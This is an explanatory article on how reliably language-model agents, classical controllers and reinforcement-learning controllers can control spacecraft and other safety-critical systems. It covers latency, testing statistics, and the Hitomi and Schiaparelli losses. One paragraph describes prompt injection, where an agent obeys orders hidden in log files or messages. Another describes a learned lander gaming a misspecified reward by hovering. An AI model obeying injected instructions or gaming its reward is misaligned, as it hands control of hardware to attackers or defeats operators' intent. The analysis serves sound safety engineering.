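# Reliability of Language-Model Agents in Control of Spacecraft and Other Safety-Critical Systems

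## How spacecraft are controlled and what reliability means

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop, in which the model receives observations, selects actions to carry out through software tools or commands, and uses the results to select its next action. Researchers have used these agents to steer simulated spacecraft, plan satellite operations and, in a few cases, work on real missions. Whether to trust an agent in command depends on how often it makes mistakes, which part of the work it does, and what safeguards, if any, keep its mistakes from affecting the hardware.

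Spacecraft are a hard test of reliability. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) puts the cost of a typical mission at hundreds of millions of dollars and notes that after a loss, the positions of the planets can delay the next launch opportunity by years. Nobody can visit most spacecraft to repair them, and instructions from Earth arrive late. Engineers have long coped with these constraints by leaving fast decisions to simple onboard programs and slow ones to people, and a language model has to fit somewhere into that arrangement.

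### One attitude correction

A spacecraft's attitude is its orientation. NASA's *Onboard Systems*, a chapter of an introductory course on spaceflight, explains that an interplanetary craft's main antenna is useful only when it points to within a fraction of a degree of Earth, and that on many craft the solar panels must track the Sun. Suppose a small satellite has drifted one degree from its target attitude.

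The correction starts with a measurement of the satellite's orientation. A star tracker, a camera with a built-in star catalogue, recognises the stars in its view and calculates the orientation from them. In an overview of small-satellite hardware, NASA lists 8 arcseconds, about 1/450 of a degree, as the state of the art for these devices. Gyroscopes measure how fast the satellite is turning. They keep working when no star fix is available, but their readings drift. An estimation program uses the gyroscope readings to update the orientation estimate during short gaps between star fixes, and uses each fix to remove the error that has built up since the last one. The program then outputs an angle error (here one degree) and a rate of rotation.

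A control program then converts the two numbers into a torque, or twisting force. A common rule for this is proportional-derivative control, or PD control:

torque = −Kp × (angle error) − Kd × (rotation rate)

The Kp term pushes the satellite towards its target, harder the further away it is. The Kd term slows the satellite so that it does not swing past the target and back again. Engineers choose Kp and Kd to suit the satellite's mass and the strength of its motors.

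The torque comes from a reaction wheel, a heavy wheel on an electric motor inside the craft. When the motor spins the wheel one way, the craft turns the other way. The star tracker measures again, the error is now perhaps 0.9 degrees, and the loop repeats, typically several times a second. Sunlight and uneven gravity keep pushing on the craft, and the wheels absorb the push by spinning faster. A wheel at its maximum speed can give no more torque in that direction, so thrusters or magnetic coils must occasionally apply an external torque while the wheel slows down.

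This loop corrects small errors because it repeats. If one torque is 10% too large, the next measurement shows the excess and the next command removes it. Latency, the time between an observation and the command based on it, does more harm. If a satellite turns at one degree per second and its controller takes five seconds to answer, every command is based on an angle that is five degrees out of date. The correction may then push the satellite the wrong way, and the swings can grow instead of shrinking. A language model that needs seconds to reply has this problem no matter how good the reply is.

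### The layers above the loop

The target attitude used in the PD rule comes from guidance, the software that computes the path or series of attitudes for the control loop to follow. Guidance requires a lot of computation during an engine burn or a landing, but little during the months of coasting in between.

People or software must also plan the spacecraft's activities, a level above guidance. Earth Observing One (EO-1), a NASA satellite launched in 2000, shows how software can do part of this planning. Chien and colleagues describe an onboard program that schedules observations within the limits of power and other resources. If image analysis finds fresh lava on Mount Etna, the planner adds an observation of Etna to a later orbit, then moves or deletes activities to remove conflicts one at a time until none remain. Planning takes tens of minutes, but a second program, which expands the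 plan into detailed commands, responds to problems within seconds. It passes the commands to the satellite's original flight software, which runs the fast control loops and has its own independent fault protection. The designers also built the safety limits into every layer where they could, so that a fault in one layer alone would not cause the satellite to exceed them.

| Layer | What it settles | Usual time scale |
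|---|---|---|
| Attitude control | Torques from wheels and thrusters | Fractions of a second |
| Guidance | The path or attitude to follow | Seconds to minutes during a manoeuvre |
| Plan execution | The next detailed command | Seconds |
| Activity planning | Which tasks to do, and when | Tens of minutes on EO-1 |
| Ground control | Goals, command sequences, repairs | Hours to weeks |

Fault protection programs run alongside all of these, checking for signs of failure and triggering a fixed response. Some react within a fraction of a second, such as a check on engine thrust. Others are slow. NASA's *Onboard Systems* describes a timer that restarts each time the craft receives a command from Earth. If the timer runs out, after a week for example, the software treats the receiver as failed and switches to spare hardware.

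### Distance and gaps in contact

Radio signals travel at the speed of light but still take about 4 to 24 minutes to travel one way between Earth and Mars, depending on the planets' positions, according to ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time*. When the Curiosity rover landed in 2012, the delay was 13 minutes 48 seconds and the descent through the atmosphere took about seven minutes, so the landing had already succeeded or failed before the first signal from the descent reached Earth. For routine work, controllers send chains of commands that keep a spacecraft going for days or weeks, according to ESA's *Adventures in time and space*.

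A satellite in low Earth orbit is only milliseconds away by radio, but it is out of view of its ground stations most of the time. Chien and colleagues give eight ten-minute contacts a day as typical, a total of 80 minutes, with gaps averaging nearly three hours. Some deep-space craft communicate with Earth once a week or less.

Running the language model on board would avoid the delay, but computing power is scarce there. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Satellite Intelligence*, estimate that a small satellite in low orbit can spare 10 to 50 watts for its computing payload. Memory ranges from about 1 gigabyte on the smallest craft to between 8 and 32 gigabytes on those with graphics processors. Models with billions of parameters easily fill that memory. The usual choice is therefore between a small model on board and a large one on the ground that can reach the craft only during contacts.

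### Safe mode and its limits

When fault protection cannot fix a problem, it usually puts the craft into safe mode, a minimal state in which the craft waits for help. NASA's published design principles for flight software require that in this state the craft generates more power than it uses, holds a stable temperature and attitude, accepts commands, and sends a signal at predictable times. It should be able to stay in safe mode for about 14 days. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a guideline from the NASA laboratory that built the Voyager probes, adds that the craft drops its stored sequence of commands and switches off everything nonessential.

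Safe mode works because most of a mission can be paused while the craft waits for instructions. But a lander that pauses halfway down will crash, and a probe that stops its braking burn early will fly past the planet. During critical events such as entry into orbit, JPL reverses the usual priorities, and fault protection must put completing the event ahead of keeping the craft safe.

The Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous (NEAR) probe ran into this difficulty on 20 December 1998, at the start of the burn meant to take it to the asteroid Eros. Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues (1999), in *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998*, found that the normal jolt of ignition exceeded a safety threshold that engineers had set too low. The software stopped the engine within a fraction of a second and ordered safe mode, as its designers intended. But the script for an aborted burn lacked a command,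 and the probe began to turn uncontrollably. Engineers lost its signal 37 seconds after ignition and did not regain it for 27 hours, during which the probe fired its thrusters thousands of times and used 29 kilograms of fuel. Signals from NEAR took 20 minutes 42 seconds to arrive, so when engineers saw the engine start, the probe had already been silent for about twenty minutes. The onboard software eventually stabilised the probe, and a later burn saved the mission, with a delay of 13 months. The review board could not fully explain the episode.

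Fault protection exists mainly to catch broken hardware. JPL does not require it to guard against operator errors, and usually not against design errors either. A valid but mistaken command from a language-model agent is an operator error, so a spacecraft built to this guideline might execute it. Safe mode can also be flawed. NASA attributes the loss of its Lewis satellite to a flawed safe mode that the operations team relied on without proof that it worked.

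### Three kinds of controller

Classical controllers, such as the PD rule, compute commands by a fixed rule from a mathematical model of the system. Model predictive control is a more elaborate classical method. At each step, it uses the model to predict the effects of various command sequences over a set period, chooses the best sequence within the limits on fuel or thrust, and carries out only the first command. It then repeats the process from the new measurement. According to *Large Language Models as Autonomous Spacecraft Operators in Kerbal Space Program* (Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and Linares, 2025), classical methods have provided reliable spacecraft operations but require much tuning and a precise model of the craft's motion. Their guarantees weaken when the real craft behaves differently from the model.

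A reinforcement-learning controller is a neural network that learns by trial and reward, nearly always in simulation. A simulated lander might earn points for a soft touchdown and lose them for wasted fuel. Over a very large number of attempts, training adjusts the network until its commands score well. The trained network maps measurements to commands in milliseconds. Engineers don't have to write the control rule by hand, but they also can't read it from the network, and it may fail in conditions that the simulator never produced.

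A language-model agent doesn't need to be trained for the particular spacecraft. Carrasco and colleagues wrote the readings from a simulated spacecraft (positions, velocities, remaining propellant) into a text prompt, and the model replied with a thrust command such as forward, left and up. They used GPT-3.5 and LLaMA, which are now old models. The appeal is that a single model can read a manual, interpret an unusual alarm and write a plan, but its answers are slow, vary with the wording of the prompt, and are sometimes confidently wrong.

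The severity of such a mistake depends on the model's role. In direct control, as in that experiment, the model issues the thrust, torque or switching commands, so an error reaches the hardware in one step. In a supervisory role, the model sets goals, plans or parameters, and another controller carries them out. The EO-1 planner, which is not a language model, works this way. A supervisory role gives the model more time to respond and allows for a check on the plan or a simpler controller that can override it. It does not guarantee safety, because even a perfect attitude controller will carry out a plan that drains the battery.

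### What reliability means

Engineers of emergency shutdown systems measure the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails when given one task from its real use. For an agent, a demand might be one contact with a satellite, one docking or one alarm. Failure needs to be defined in advance. For satellites, the definition could start from the decisions that *On-Orbit Space AI* (Wang, 2026) lists as critical to safety: collision avoidance, manoeuvre planning, and anything that affects attitude control or the power budget.

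"Real use" needs a definition as well. An operational profile states how often each kind of situation occurs in practice. If situation i makes up a share wᵢ of all demands and the agent fails in it with probability pᵢ, then

probability of failure on demand = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

A hypothetical agent fails one routine task in 1,000 and one emergency in five. If emergencies make up 1% of its tasks, it fails about 0.3% of all tasks, and two thirds of those failures occur in emergencies. The same agent would fail 0.1% of the tasks in a test with no emergencies and about 10% in a test where half the tasks were emergencies. A benchmark score is therefore little help in predicting an agent's reliability on a mission until someone compares the benchmark's mix of tasks with the mission's.

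Average accuracy is also misleading when a task takes many steps. If an agent gets each decision right with probability 0.99, and the decisions are independent, the chance of 100 correct decisions in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At that accuracy, an agent that issued a command every five seconds during NEAR's planned 15-minute burn would make 180 decisions and get them all right in only about 16% of attempts. To have a 99% chance of getting 100 decisions in a row right, an agent would need to be right about 9,999 times in 10,000.

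This result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Errors may instead cluster, because an agent that misreads a situation tends to go on misreading it. In the extreme case, one mission in 100 consists entirely of errors and the other 99 contain none. Accuracy per decision is still 99%, but 99% of missions succeed instead of 37%. Some errors are also harmless, since a feedback loop can correct a poor thrust command, while others, such as venting fuel, are irreversible. Useful experiments therefore measure success on whole tasks, repeat them many times and record the consequences of each failure.

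Tests also need to be large. After n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. After ten perfect runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in four (3/n is a rough approximation for so few runs). Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 perfect runs.

### Power grids, industrial plants and robots

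Other remote systems raise the same questions, because in each the physical process continues before the controller has chosen its next command, and some commands cannot be undone. In a power grid, generation has to match demand from second to second. Automatic relays disconnect a damaged line within a fraction of a second, regulators adjust the generators over seconds, and people schedule power stations hours ahead. A chemical plant has fast controllers on its valves, operators who set the targets, and a separate system for emergency shutdown. A robot's motor control loops run hundreds of times a second under a slower program that sets where the robot should go.

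Other safety-critical systems differ from spacecraft mainly in how soon help arrives and whether there is a safe way to stop. Staff can usually walk up to a pump, and a wheeled robot can brake. Shutting down a power grid causes the blackout its operators want to prevent, and a drone that cuts its motors falls. Because the operational profiles differ, failure rates measured on a spacecraft simulator do not carry over to a refinery, but the distinction between direct control and a supervisory role applies to both.

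## How each kind of controller can fail, in theory

Some failures follow from how a controller works, so engineers can list them before running any tests. For a classical controller, they can often also prove that the system will settle at its target if certain assumptions hold. Reinforcement-learning controllers rarely come with such a proof, and language models have none so far.

### What a stability proof guarantees

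A control loop is stable if the system settles back at its target after something pushes it away. The standard method of proof, which the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892, uses a quantity that behaves like energy. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never grows as the system moves. For a satellite turning about one axis under PD control, with angle error θ, rotation rate ω and moment of inertia J (its resistance to a change in rotation), a suitable quantity is

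V = ½Jω² + ½Kpθ²

The first term is the energy of rotation, and the second resembles the energy in a stretched spring. Substituting the PD torque into the rate at which V changes leaves

rate of change of V = −Kdω²

So V falls whenever the satellite is turning. The satellite can stay at rest only at the target, because at any other angle the Kp term would start it turning again. It therefore settles at the target from every starting angle and speed, which no number of simulations could prove.

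Real satellites also face steady pushes from sunlight and gravity. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes a guarantee for this case called input-to-state stability. It means that a disturbance of limited size causes only an error of limited size, and the proof also gives the limit on the error.

The algebra above assumes that the wheel delivers any commanded torque immediately and that the values of θ and ω are correct. Real hardware violates all of these assumptions at some point. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite whose reaction wheels can each store 0.03 newton-metre-seconds of angular momentum. Its moment of inertia about one axis is about 0.043 kg m². If it tumbled about that axis faster than roughly 40 degrees per second, the wheel would reach its top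 speed before the satellite stopped turning, and no choice of Kp and Kd would help. Before launch, the team also discovered that the wheels should not run below 350 revolutions per minute in either direction, because the speed estimate there could be inaccurate. A proof written before that discovery could have been mathematically correct, but it would not have accounted for this limit.

A satellite can also spin faster than its gyroscope can measure. Software that works out the attitude by adding up gyroscope readings will then get the wrong attitude, and the wheels will turn the satellite to point in the wrong direction. But a classical controller always computes the same command from the same inputs and internal state, so engineers can replay the recorded data and find the assumption that was wrong.

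### What training leaves out

A reinforcement-learning controller depends on its simulator much as a proof depends on its model. The difference between the simulator and the real system is called the simulation-to-reality gap. Djebko and colleagues, who trained an attitude controller for InnoCube, note that neural networks tend to do well within the range of situations they trained on and badly outside it. A common remedy is domain randomization, in which engineers vary the simulator between attempts so that the real craft is likely to fall within the simulated range. Djebko and colleagues shifted the orbit's highest and lowest points by up to five kilometres either way and also varied the satellite's moments of inertia. Randomization protects only against errors in quantities that somebody thought to vary, so it would not have covered the unreliable band of wheel speeds until the team knew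 about it.

A spacecraft can also drift into unfamiliar states during an ordinary manoeuvre. Zucchelli, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models as Space Systems Controllers*, encountered this problem when training language models on examples of optimal orbit transfers. The example paths converged towards the end of the transfer, so a small disturbance there could put the spacecraft in a state that no example covered. They therefore added 800 paths that began partway along the route and then deviated from it. Reinforcement learning has a similar weakness, because a network that has become good at a task rarely visits the states that follow a mistake.

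A reward can be wrong even when the simulator is perfect. Suppose a simulated lander loses 1,000 points for a crash and one point per kilogram of fuel burned, and each attempt ends after five minutes. If landing is difficult, the network may score best by hovering until time runs out. If the reward leaves out wear on the thruster valves, the network may fire the thrusters hundreds of times to save a little fuel. The score looks excellent in both cases, so the engineers have to watch what the lander does.

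After training, the network is usually a fixed function, so its failures are about as repeatable as a classical controller's. Researchers have produced stability certificates for some learned controllers. According to Du and Chan, language models have no working equivalent, and the exact methods for verifying neural networks do not scale to models of that size.

### Failures of language models

A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and software draws one according to those probabilities. Another program then extracts the command from the finished text, which fails if the model has written "left" where a number is required. *Language Models are Spacecraft Operators* (2024) attributes most failures of an untuned GPT-3.5 to incorrect calls to the command function. In similar experiments,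 Carrasco and colleagues found that one bad call tended to cause more errors later. Malformed commands have become the easiest of these failures to prevent, because software can now restrict a model's output to a valid format, but a correctly formatted command can still be the wrong one.

For example, the model may report a propellant reading that was not in the telemetry, or plan around a valve that the spacecraft does not have. The tone of the text does not reveal such errors, and Du and Chan point out that the probabilities the model assigns to its own words do not reveal its true error rate either. Catching an invented fact requires comparing it with an independent record.

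Arithmetic is a related weakness, though it is shrinking. Carrasco and colleagues found that better prompts did not overcome their models' difficulty with large numbers, so they calculated the direction of relative motion in ordinary code and put the result in the prompt. They exclude newer models trained to reason step by step from this finding. Even older models can produce good numerical commands after training on a narrow task. Zucchelli and colleagues trained Llama-2, a model with 13 billion parameters, to steady an unstable mass on a spring, a simple problem with a known optimal controller. After training on one example trajectory, the model's control cost was 12 times the optimum. After training on 30, it matched the optimum, and it stayed within about 4% of it from starting points far outside the training data. Language models can therefore control a system using numbers written as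 text, but this result covers only one linear problem and may not hold for others.

Because software draws each token at random, the same prompt can produce different commands on different runs. Always choosing the most probable token removes this deliberate randomness, but rounding differences on shared hardware can still change an answer. Small changes in the prompt's wording can also change the commands. Carrasco and colleagues wrote many versions of their prompt, ran each in the simulator and kept the best. This is sensible, but the best prompt's score is probably too high because part of its lead was luck, so a fair estimate requires new test cases.

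An agent also loses information as it works. The service Carrasco and colleagues used stored nothing between calls, so their program attached the last few exchanges to each new prompt and dropped anything older. Current models accept far longer inputs, but over months of operation an agent still has to discard or summarise old text. If the summary omits that a heater failed in March, the agent may switch to that heater in June.

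The last weakness on the list, prompt injection, has no close equivalent in a PD controller. An agent receives its instructions and data as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence in a log file or message that is phrased as an order. False sensor readings can mislead a classical controller, but they cannot give it a new goal. Du and Chan observe that in a physical system, manipulating an agent's instructions also manipulates the commands sent to its actuators.

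Du and Chan also set out what a stability proof would need if a language model only chose the settings of a conventional controller. Suppose the model's setting differs from the ideal one by δ. If the inner loop has input-to-state stability and δ stays within a known limit, the whole system stays within a known distance of where it should be. They call this a design template rather than a theorem, because nobody can yet supply the limit on δ in general. A range check on each setting helps, but a setting inside the range can still be disastrous, such as a valid attitude that points a telescope at the Sun.

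In the table below, a failure is repeatable if the same inputs reproduce it, detectable if another program could identify it before it causes harm, and bounded if engineers can state in advance how large an error it can cause. The entries describe typical cases and do not account for the safeguards of a particular spacecraft.

| Controller | Failure | Repeatable? | Detectable? | Bounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
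| Classical | Inaccurate model of the craft | Yes | Usually, from growing errors | Within the proven margin |
| Classical | Sensor out of range | Yes | Often, by comparing sensors | Only if the proof covers the error |
| Classical | Actuator at its limit | Yes | Yes, from wheel speed or torque | The torque is, the motion may not be |
| Reinforcement learning | Simulation-to-reality gap | Yes | Partly, from poor tracking | The command is, the motion is not |
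| Reinforcement learning | Misspecified reward | Yes | Hard, because scores look good | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Unfamiliar state | Yes | Partly, by checking the training range | The command is, the motion is not |
| Language model | Malformed command | Not reliably | Yes, by a parser | Yes, if a safe default exists |
| Language model | Invented fact | Not reliably | Only against independent data | No |
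| Language model | Arithmetic error | Not reliably | Yes, by recalculating | No |
| Language model | Run-to-run variation | No | Partly, by asking again | No |
| Language model | Sensitivity to wording | Partly | In tests with reworded prompts | No |
| Language model | Lost context | Often | Only against a separate record | No |
| Language model | Latency | Varies with load | Yes, by a timer | Only with a time limit and a fallback |
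| Language model | Instructions hidden in data | Not reliably | Hard | No |

### How much delay a loop tolerates

Latency is the only entry in the language-model rows that engineers can analyse with standard control theory. Corrections that arrive too late can make a satellite's swings grow instead of shrink.

Two numbers describe how close a loop is to that point. The crossover frequency is the frequency at which the loop's overall amplification falls to one, and it roughly marks the fastest swing the loop can control. The phase margin is the extra lag, as an angle, that corrections at that frequency can have before they start to feed the swing. A delay of τ seconds adds a lag of ωτ radians at frequency ω, so

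largest tolerable delay = phase margin in radians ÷ crossover frequency

A comfortable phase margin of 60 degrees is 1.05 radians. With that margin, a slow loop with a crossover frequency of 0.1 radians per second, where one oscillation takes about a minute, can tolerate a delay of about 10 seconds. A faster loop with a crossover frequency of 1 radian per second, where one oscillation takes about six seconds, can tolerate about 1 second. A model that takes five seconds to reply uses up nearly half the delay the slow loop can tolerate and makes the fast loop unstable.

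The actual limit on reply time is lower, because the agent also holds each command until the next one is ready. Holding a command for T seconds adds an average delay of T/2, so an agent that sends a new query as soon as the last reply arrives has an effective delay of one and a half times its reply time. The slow loop therefore stays stable only if replies take less than about seven seconds, and the fast loop only if they take less than about 0.7 seconds. With five-second replies, the slow loop has 17 degrees of phase margin left, so it is stable but overshoots by a large amount.

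These figures assume a constant reply time. A busy server or a lost connection can leave the previous command in force for much longer. That may do no harm if the command was to hold an attitude, but if it was to fire a thruster, the thruster would keep firing.

*Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026), a paper on managing computing resources, treats the model's latency as a lower bound on the latency of the whole control system. Larger models can do more but reply more slowly, and a slower control loop has fewer chances to correct errors. The paper therefore gives the model a supervisory role, in which it chooses a configuration once per request.

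In *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*, Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995) define reliability as the probability that the system plans and carries out a successful response before its deadline. They note that such software can fail even when it contains no bugs. By their definition, a correct docking command that arrives after the collision is a failure, and any test of an agent should count it as one.

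### What a run of successes can prove

Without a general limit on a language model's errors, most of the evidence has to come from tests. If an agent fails each task with probability p, and the tasks are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which equals 0.05 when np is about 3. After n successes in a row, the 3/n rule therefore puts p below 3/n with about 95% confidence, because a higher p would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

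Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,700 trials in total to show the same thing. Kerbal Space Program, the game that Carrasco and colleagues used as a simulator, cannot run faster than real time, so running 3,000 half-hour encounters on one copy would take about two months, which is tedious but possible.

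Safety-critical software often has to meet very strict reliability requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose probability of failure on a 10-hour mission may be only one in a billion, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce the first failure.

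The two NASA engineers considered whether a tester could verify a program's reliability sooner by extrapolating from bugs already fixed. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after programmers removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Running several separately written versions and taking a vote does not avoid the problem, because the calculation then depends on how often the versions fail together, which is just as hard to measure.

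Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that make few decisions, because they have fewer chances to fail. This matters for a language model in a supervisory role. If a system receives one input per day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their formula gives a test time of 1.3 years for the same one-in-a-billion requirement. A language model that needs 10 seconds per reply would take 100 times as long, or about 130 years on one machine. A hundred machines could finish in 1.3 years, but they would have to run more than 400 million queries in total. Something would also have to judge whether each answer was right.

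Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what a person with no prior opinion should believe after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. Their answer for the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 without failure is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9%. A tester who wants to claim much more needs other evidence, such as a record with very similar products. Littlewood and Strigini add that the test cases must statistically match real use, and they warn that engineers cannot assume software behaves smoothly between tested cases. A program may fail on an input that lies between two it handles correctly, unlike a beam, which will hold nine tonnes if it holds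 ten. Language models are an extreme case because they are sensitive to wording.

A robotic spacecraft with nobody on board may not need the failure rate of one in a billion hours required of airliners. Littlewood and Strigini show why that requirement is reasonable for airliners. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it amounts to about a 10% chance of ever having such a failure. A small satellite may need only one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, which testing can reach. They cite guidance for the British nuclear industry that no one may assume a failure probability better than one in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that the limit depends on the system and the evidence, rejecting some readers' view that such figures are universal. They also noted that cheap computing had made very long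 simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then about the simulator and the program that judges each result.

### Why an update resets the count

All of these calculations assume that the system being tested does not change. Littlewood and Strigini point out that repairing a fault can introduce a new one, and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

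A new version of a language model may differ from the old one in billions of parameters. A new prompt changes no parameters but can change every answer. In either case, the 3,000 clean trials were run on an agent that is no longer in use, and the count for the new agent starts at zero. Good results with earlier versions are some evidence that the new one will work, but weaker evidence than people may expect. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing was known about its reliability beforehand, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five good versions of an agent, that is about 86%.

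Conventional software has the same problem in a milder form. When engineers change one module and can show that the change doesn't affect the others, much of the old evidence still applies. Nobody can yet divide a language model into parts that can be shown to be independent in this way. An operator can at least keep the model and prompt fixed, which is easier with a copy on the operator's own hardware than with an online service whose provider retires old versions. But the agent's faults then remain too, and each repair has to be important enough to justify a new series of tests.

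### Proofs and their assumptions

A defender of language models could reply that conventional software doesn't meet this standard either, and Littlewood and Strigini largely agree. A proof can contain mistakes, and the formal description it relies on may not match the real system and its surroundings. They suggest estimating the probability that each important assumption holds and including it in the result. If a controller never fails while its assumptions are true, but there is a 1% chance that one of them is false, the cautious estimate of its failure probability is 1%. In their 2011 article they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

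Industrial standards reflect how hard it is to show extremely high reliability through statistical testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, recommends such testing most strongly at its strictest level, while acknowledging this difficulty. The aviation guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini examined set no numerical target for software errors and relied on good practice.

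The reply is a fair objection to treating a proof as certainty, but it does not put the two kinds of controller on an equal footing. A proof about a PD controller rests on a short list of assumptions that engineers can test one at a time. For example, they can measure a reaction wheel's torque on a bench, or turn a gyroscope faster until its readings stop rising. Language models have no such proof yet, so engineers have no such list to test. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only when engineers design a system with verification in mind, and no one designed large language models that way.

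## The flight record of conventional and reinforcement-learning controllers

Whether a language model would do better than existing controllers depends on how those controllers fail in flight. Official inquiries provide the best evidence because they can trace a failure step by step. Three failures, two from 2016 and one from 1999, have well-documented causes, and none of the investigations attributed the failure to the mathematics of a control rule.

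### Hitomi

Hitomi, a 2.7-tonne Japanese X-ray telescope, broke apart in orbit on 26 March 2016, 38 days after launch. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) from Japan's space agency, JAXA, reconstructs the sequence of events from telemetry and simulations.

After each turn to a new target, Hitomi's software reset the program that used star-tracker readings to correct for gyroscope drift, and made it very sensitive to new readings. The drift estimate jumped briefly, then returned to the correct value as more readings came in. The designers accepted the jump because a sensitive program settles sooner, which leaves more time for observing.

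On the last morning, the satellite finished a turn at about 3:22, Japan time, nine minutes after its main ground station had lost contact. The star tracker locked on at 4:10, and the drift estimate jumped to 21.7 degrees per hour, when the true figure was about 0.3. The tracker then lost its lock, probably because it found too few bright stars at a default setting that JAXA had not yet adjusted. With no star readings to correct it, the estimate stayed at 21.7.

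The tracker recovered within about four minutes, but an error of 21.7 degrees per hour adds up to one degree in less than three. The software ignored the tracker if its reading differed from the computed attitude by more than one degree, so it rejected the only correct measurement. The designers had reasoned that star readings were sometimes noisy and that the gyroscopes were fairly accurate without them.

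The control loop then used the reaction wheels to counter a rotation that did not exist, which set the satellite turning at about 22 degrees per hour, or one full turn every 16 hours.

Hitomi carried a sun sensor that could have exposed the error, but the spacecraft's fault protection instead calculated the Sun's direction from the attitude estimate, so the check contained the same error as the estimate. The designers had left the sensor out of the fault protection because its accurate range was narrower than the range of attitudes in normal operation, and false alarms would have interrupted observations. They had also discussed an automatic alarm for a long run of missing star readings, but left the monitoring to the operators, who never received clear instructions for it.

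Over the next six hours the satellite passed over foreign ground stations three times, and its telemetry showed low power and odd temperatures. JAXA had planned only distance measurements for those passes, and nobody acted on the data. Meanwhile the wheels kept gaining speed, because the magnetic coils that should have slowed them need a correct attitude to work. During the last pass the wheels held 112 newton-metre-seconds of angular momentum, close to their limit of 120.

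JAXA estimates that the reaction wheels passed their limit a few minutes later. The fault protection then switched to a safe mode that steers with thrusters, as its designers intended. But 27 days earlier, operators had sent Hitomi a faulty table of thruster settings. The satellite had extended a long instrument bench, which changed its balance, so a support company recalculated the table. One program produced negative numbers that the operator had to enter into the next program as positive ones. The operator had never done this task before, had no manual, and entered the numbers unchanged. Staff verbally arranged a simulator run without making clear that the new settings needed checking, and nobody checked them. JAXA ordered the upload without noticing that the settings had not been checked.

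With the wrong signs in the table, commands to slow the rotation could speed it up. According to JAXA's structural analysis, the solar panels and the bench would break off at 90 to 150 degrees per second, so the thrusters must have sped up the rotation by a factor of more than 10,000. The satellite broke up about half an hour after it entered safe mode.

The first failure was bad data from a frozen drift estimate. The second was the assumption that the computed attitude was more reliable than the star tracker. The operators' mistake turned a recoverable fault into a loss. The wheel limit eventually exposed the problem, but the response to it destroyed the satellite.

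### Schiaparelli

Seven months later, on 19 October 2016, the European test lander Schiaparelli hit the surface of Mars at about 540 kilometres per hour, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The fullest public account is Tolker-Nielsen's *ExoMars 2016* (2017), which summarises the inquiry he chaired as ESA's inspector general. The descent should have taken about six minutes.

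The parachute opened on schedule at about twice the speed of sound. For a moment the lander swung faster than its gyroscopes could measure. The sensor unit set a flag, and while it was set, the software used the maximum measurable rate as the lander's rotation rate. Engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, which even at 200 degrees per second would have added an error of only three degrees, but it lasted much longer. The lander was swinging back and forth while the software kept adding rotation in one direction. The computed attitude ended up about 165 degrees wrong, almost upside down.

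The swinging died away and the lander descended normally under its parachute. Its radar also worked. A radar measures distance along its beam, and for a beam along the lander's axis the software converts this to a height:

altitude = radar distance × cos(angle between the beam and the vertical)

The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres became a height of about 3.9 kilometres below the ground.

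A consistency check between the radar and the gyroscopes detected the disagreement. After the check had failed for more than five seconds, the software followed another rule and used the radar data anyway, because the lander could not land without it. The designers had considered only the possibility of a radar error, but the radar distances were correct, and the software combined them with the incorrect attitude.

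A negative altitude met the condition for releasing the parachute. The thrusters then fired, with orders to stop once the lander's energy fell below a threshold. For each kilogram of lander, that energy is

energy = ½v² + gh

where v is the speed of descent, g is Martian gravity (3.7 m/s²) and h is the altitude. With h at about −3,600 metres, the second term is roughly −13,000 joules. The total would be negative unless the lander was falling faster than about 160 metres per second, so the software shut the thrusters down as soon as it could. They had fired for 3 seconds instead of 30. The lander was still 3.7 kilometres up, and it fell for about 34 seconds.

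The inquiry found that the software had worked as specified, so the failure lay mainly in the assumptions behind the specification. ESA's simulation left out the pulsing of a parachute's area at supersonic speed. More detailed NASA simulations, run for the inquiry, often produced swings beyond the gyroscopes' limit. ESA's simulations before the flight had shown that rates above 150 degrees per second were possible, but nobody followed them up with a worst-case analysis. The project also accepted the sensor unit without measuring how long the flag lasted.

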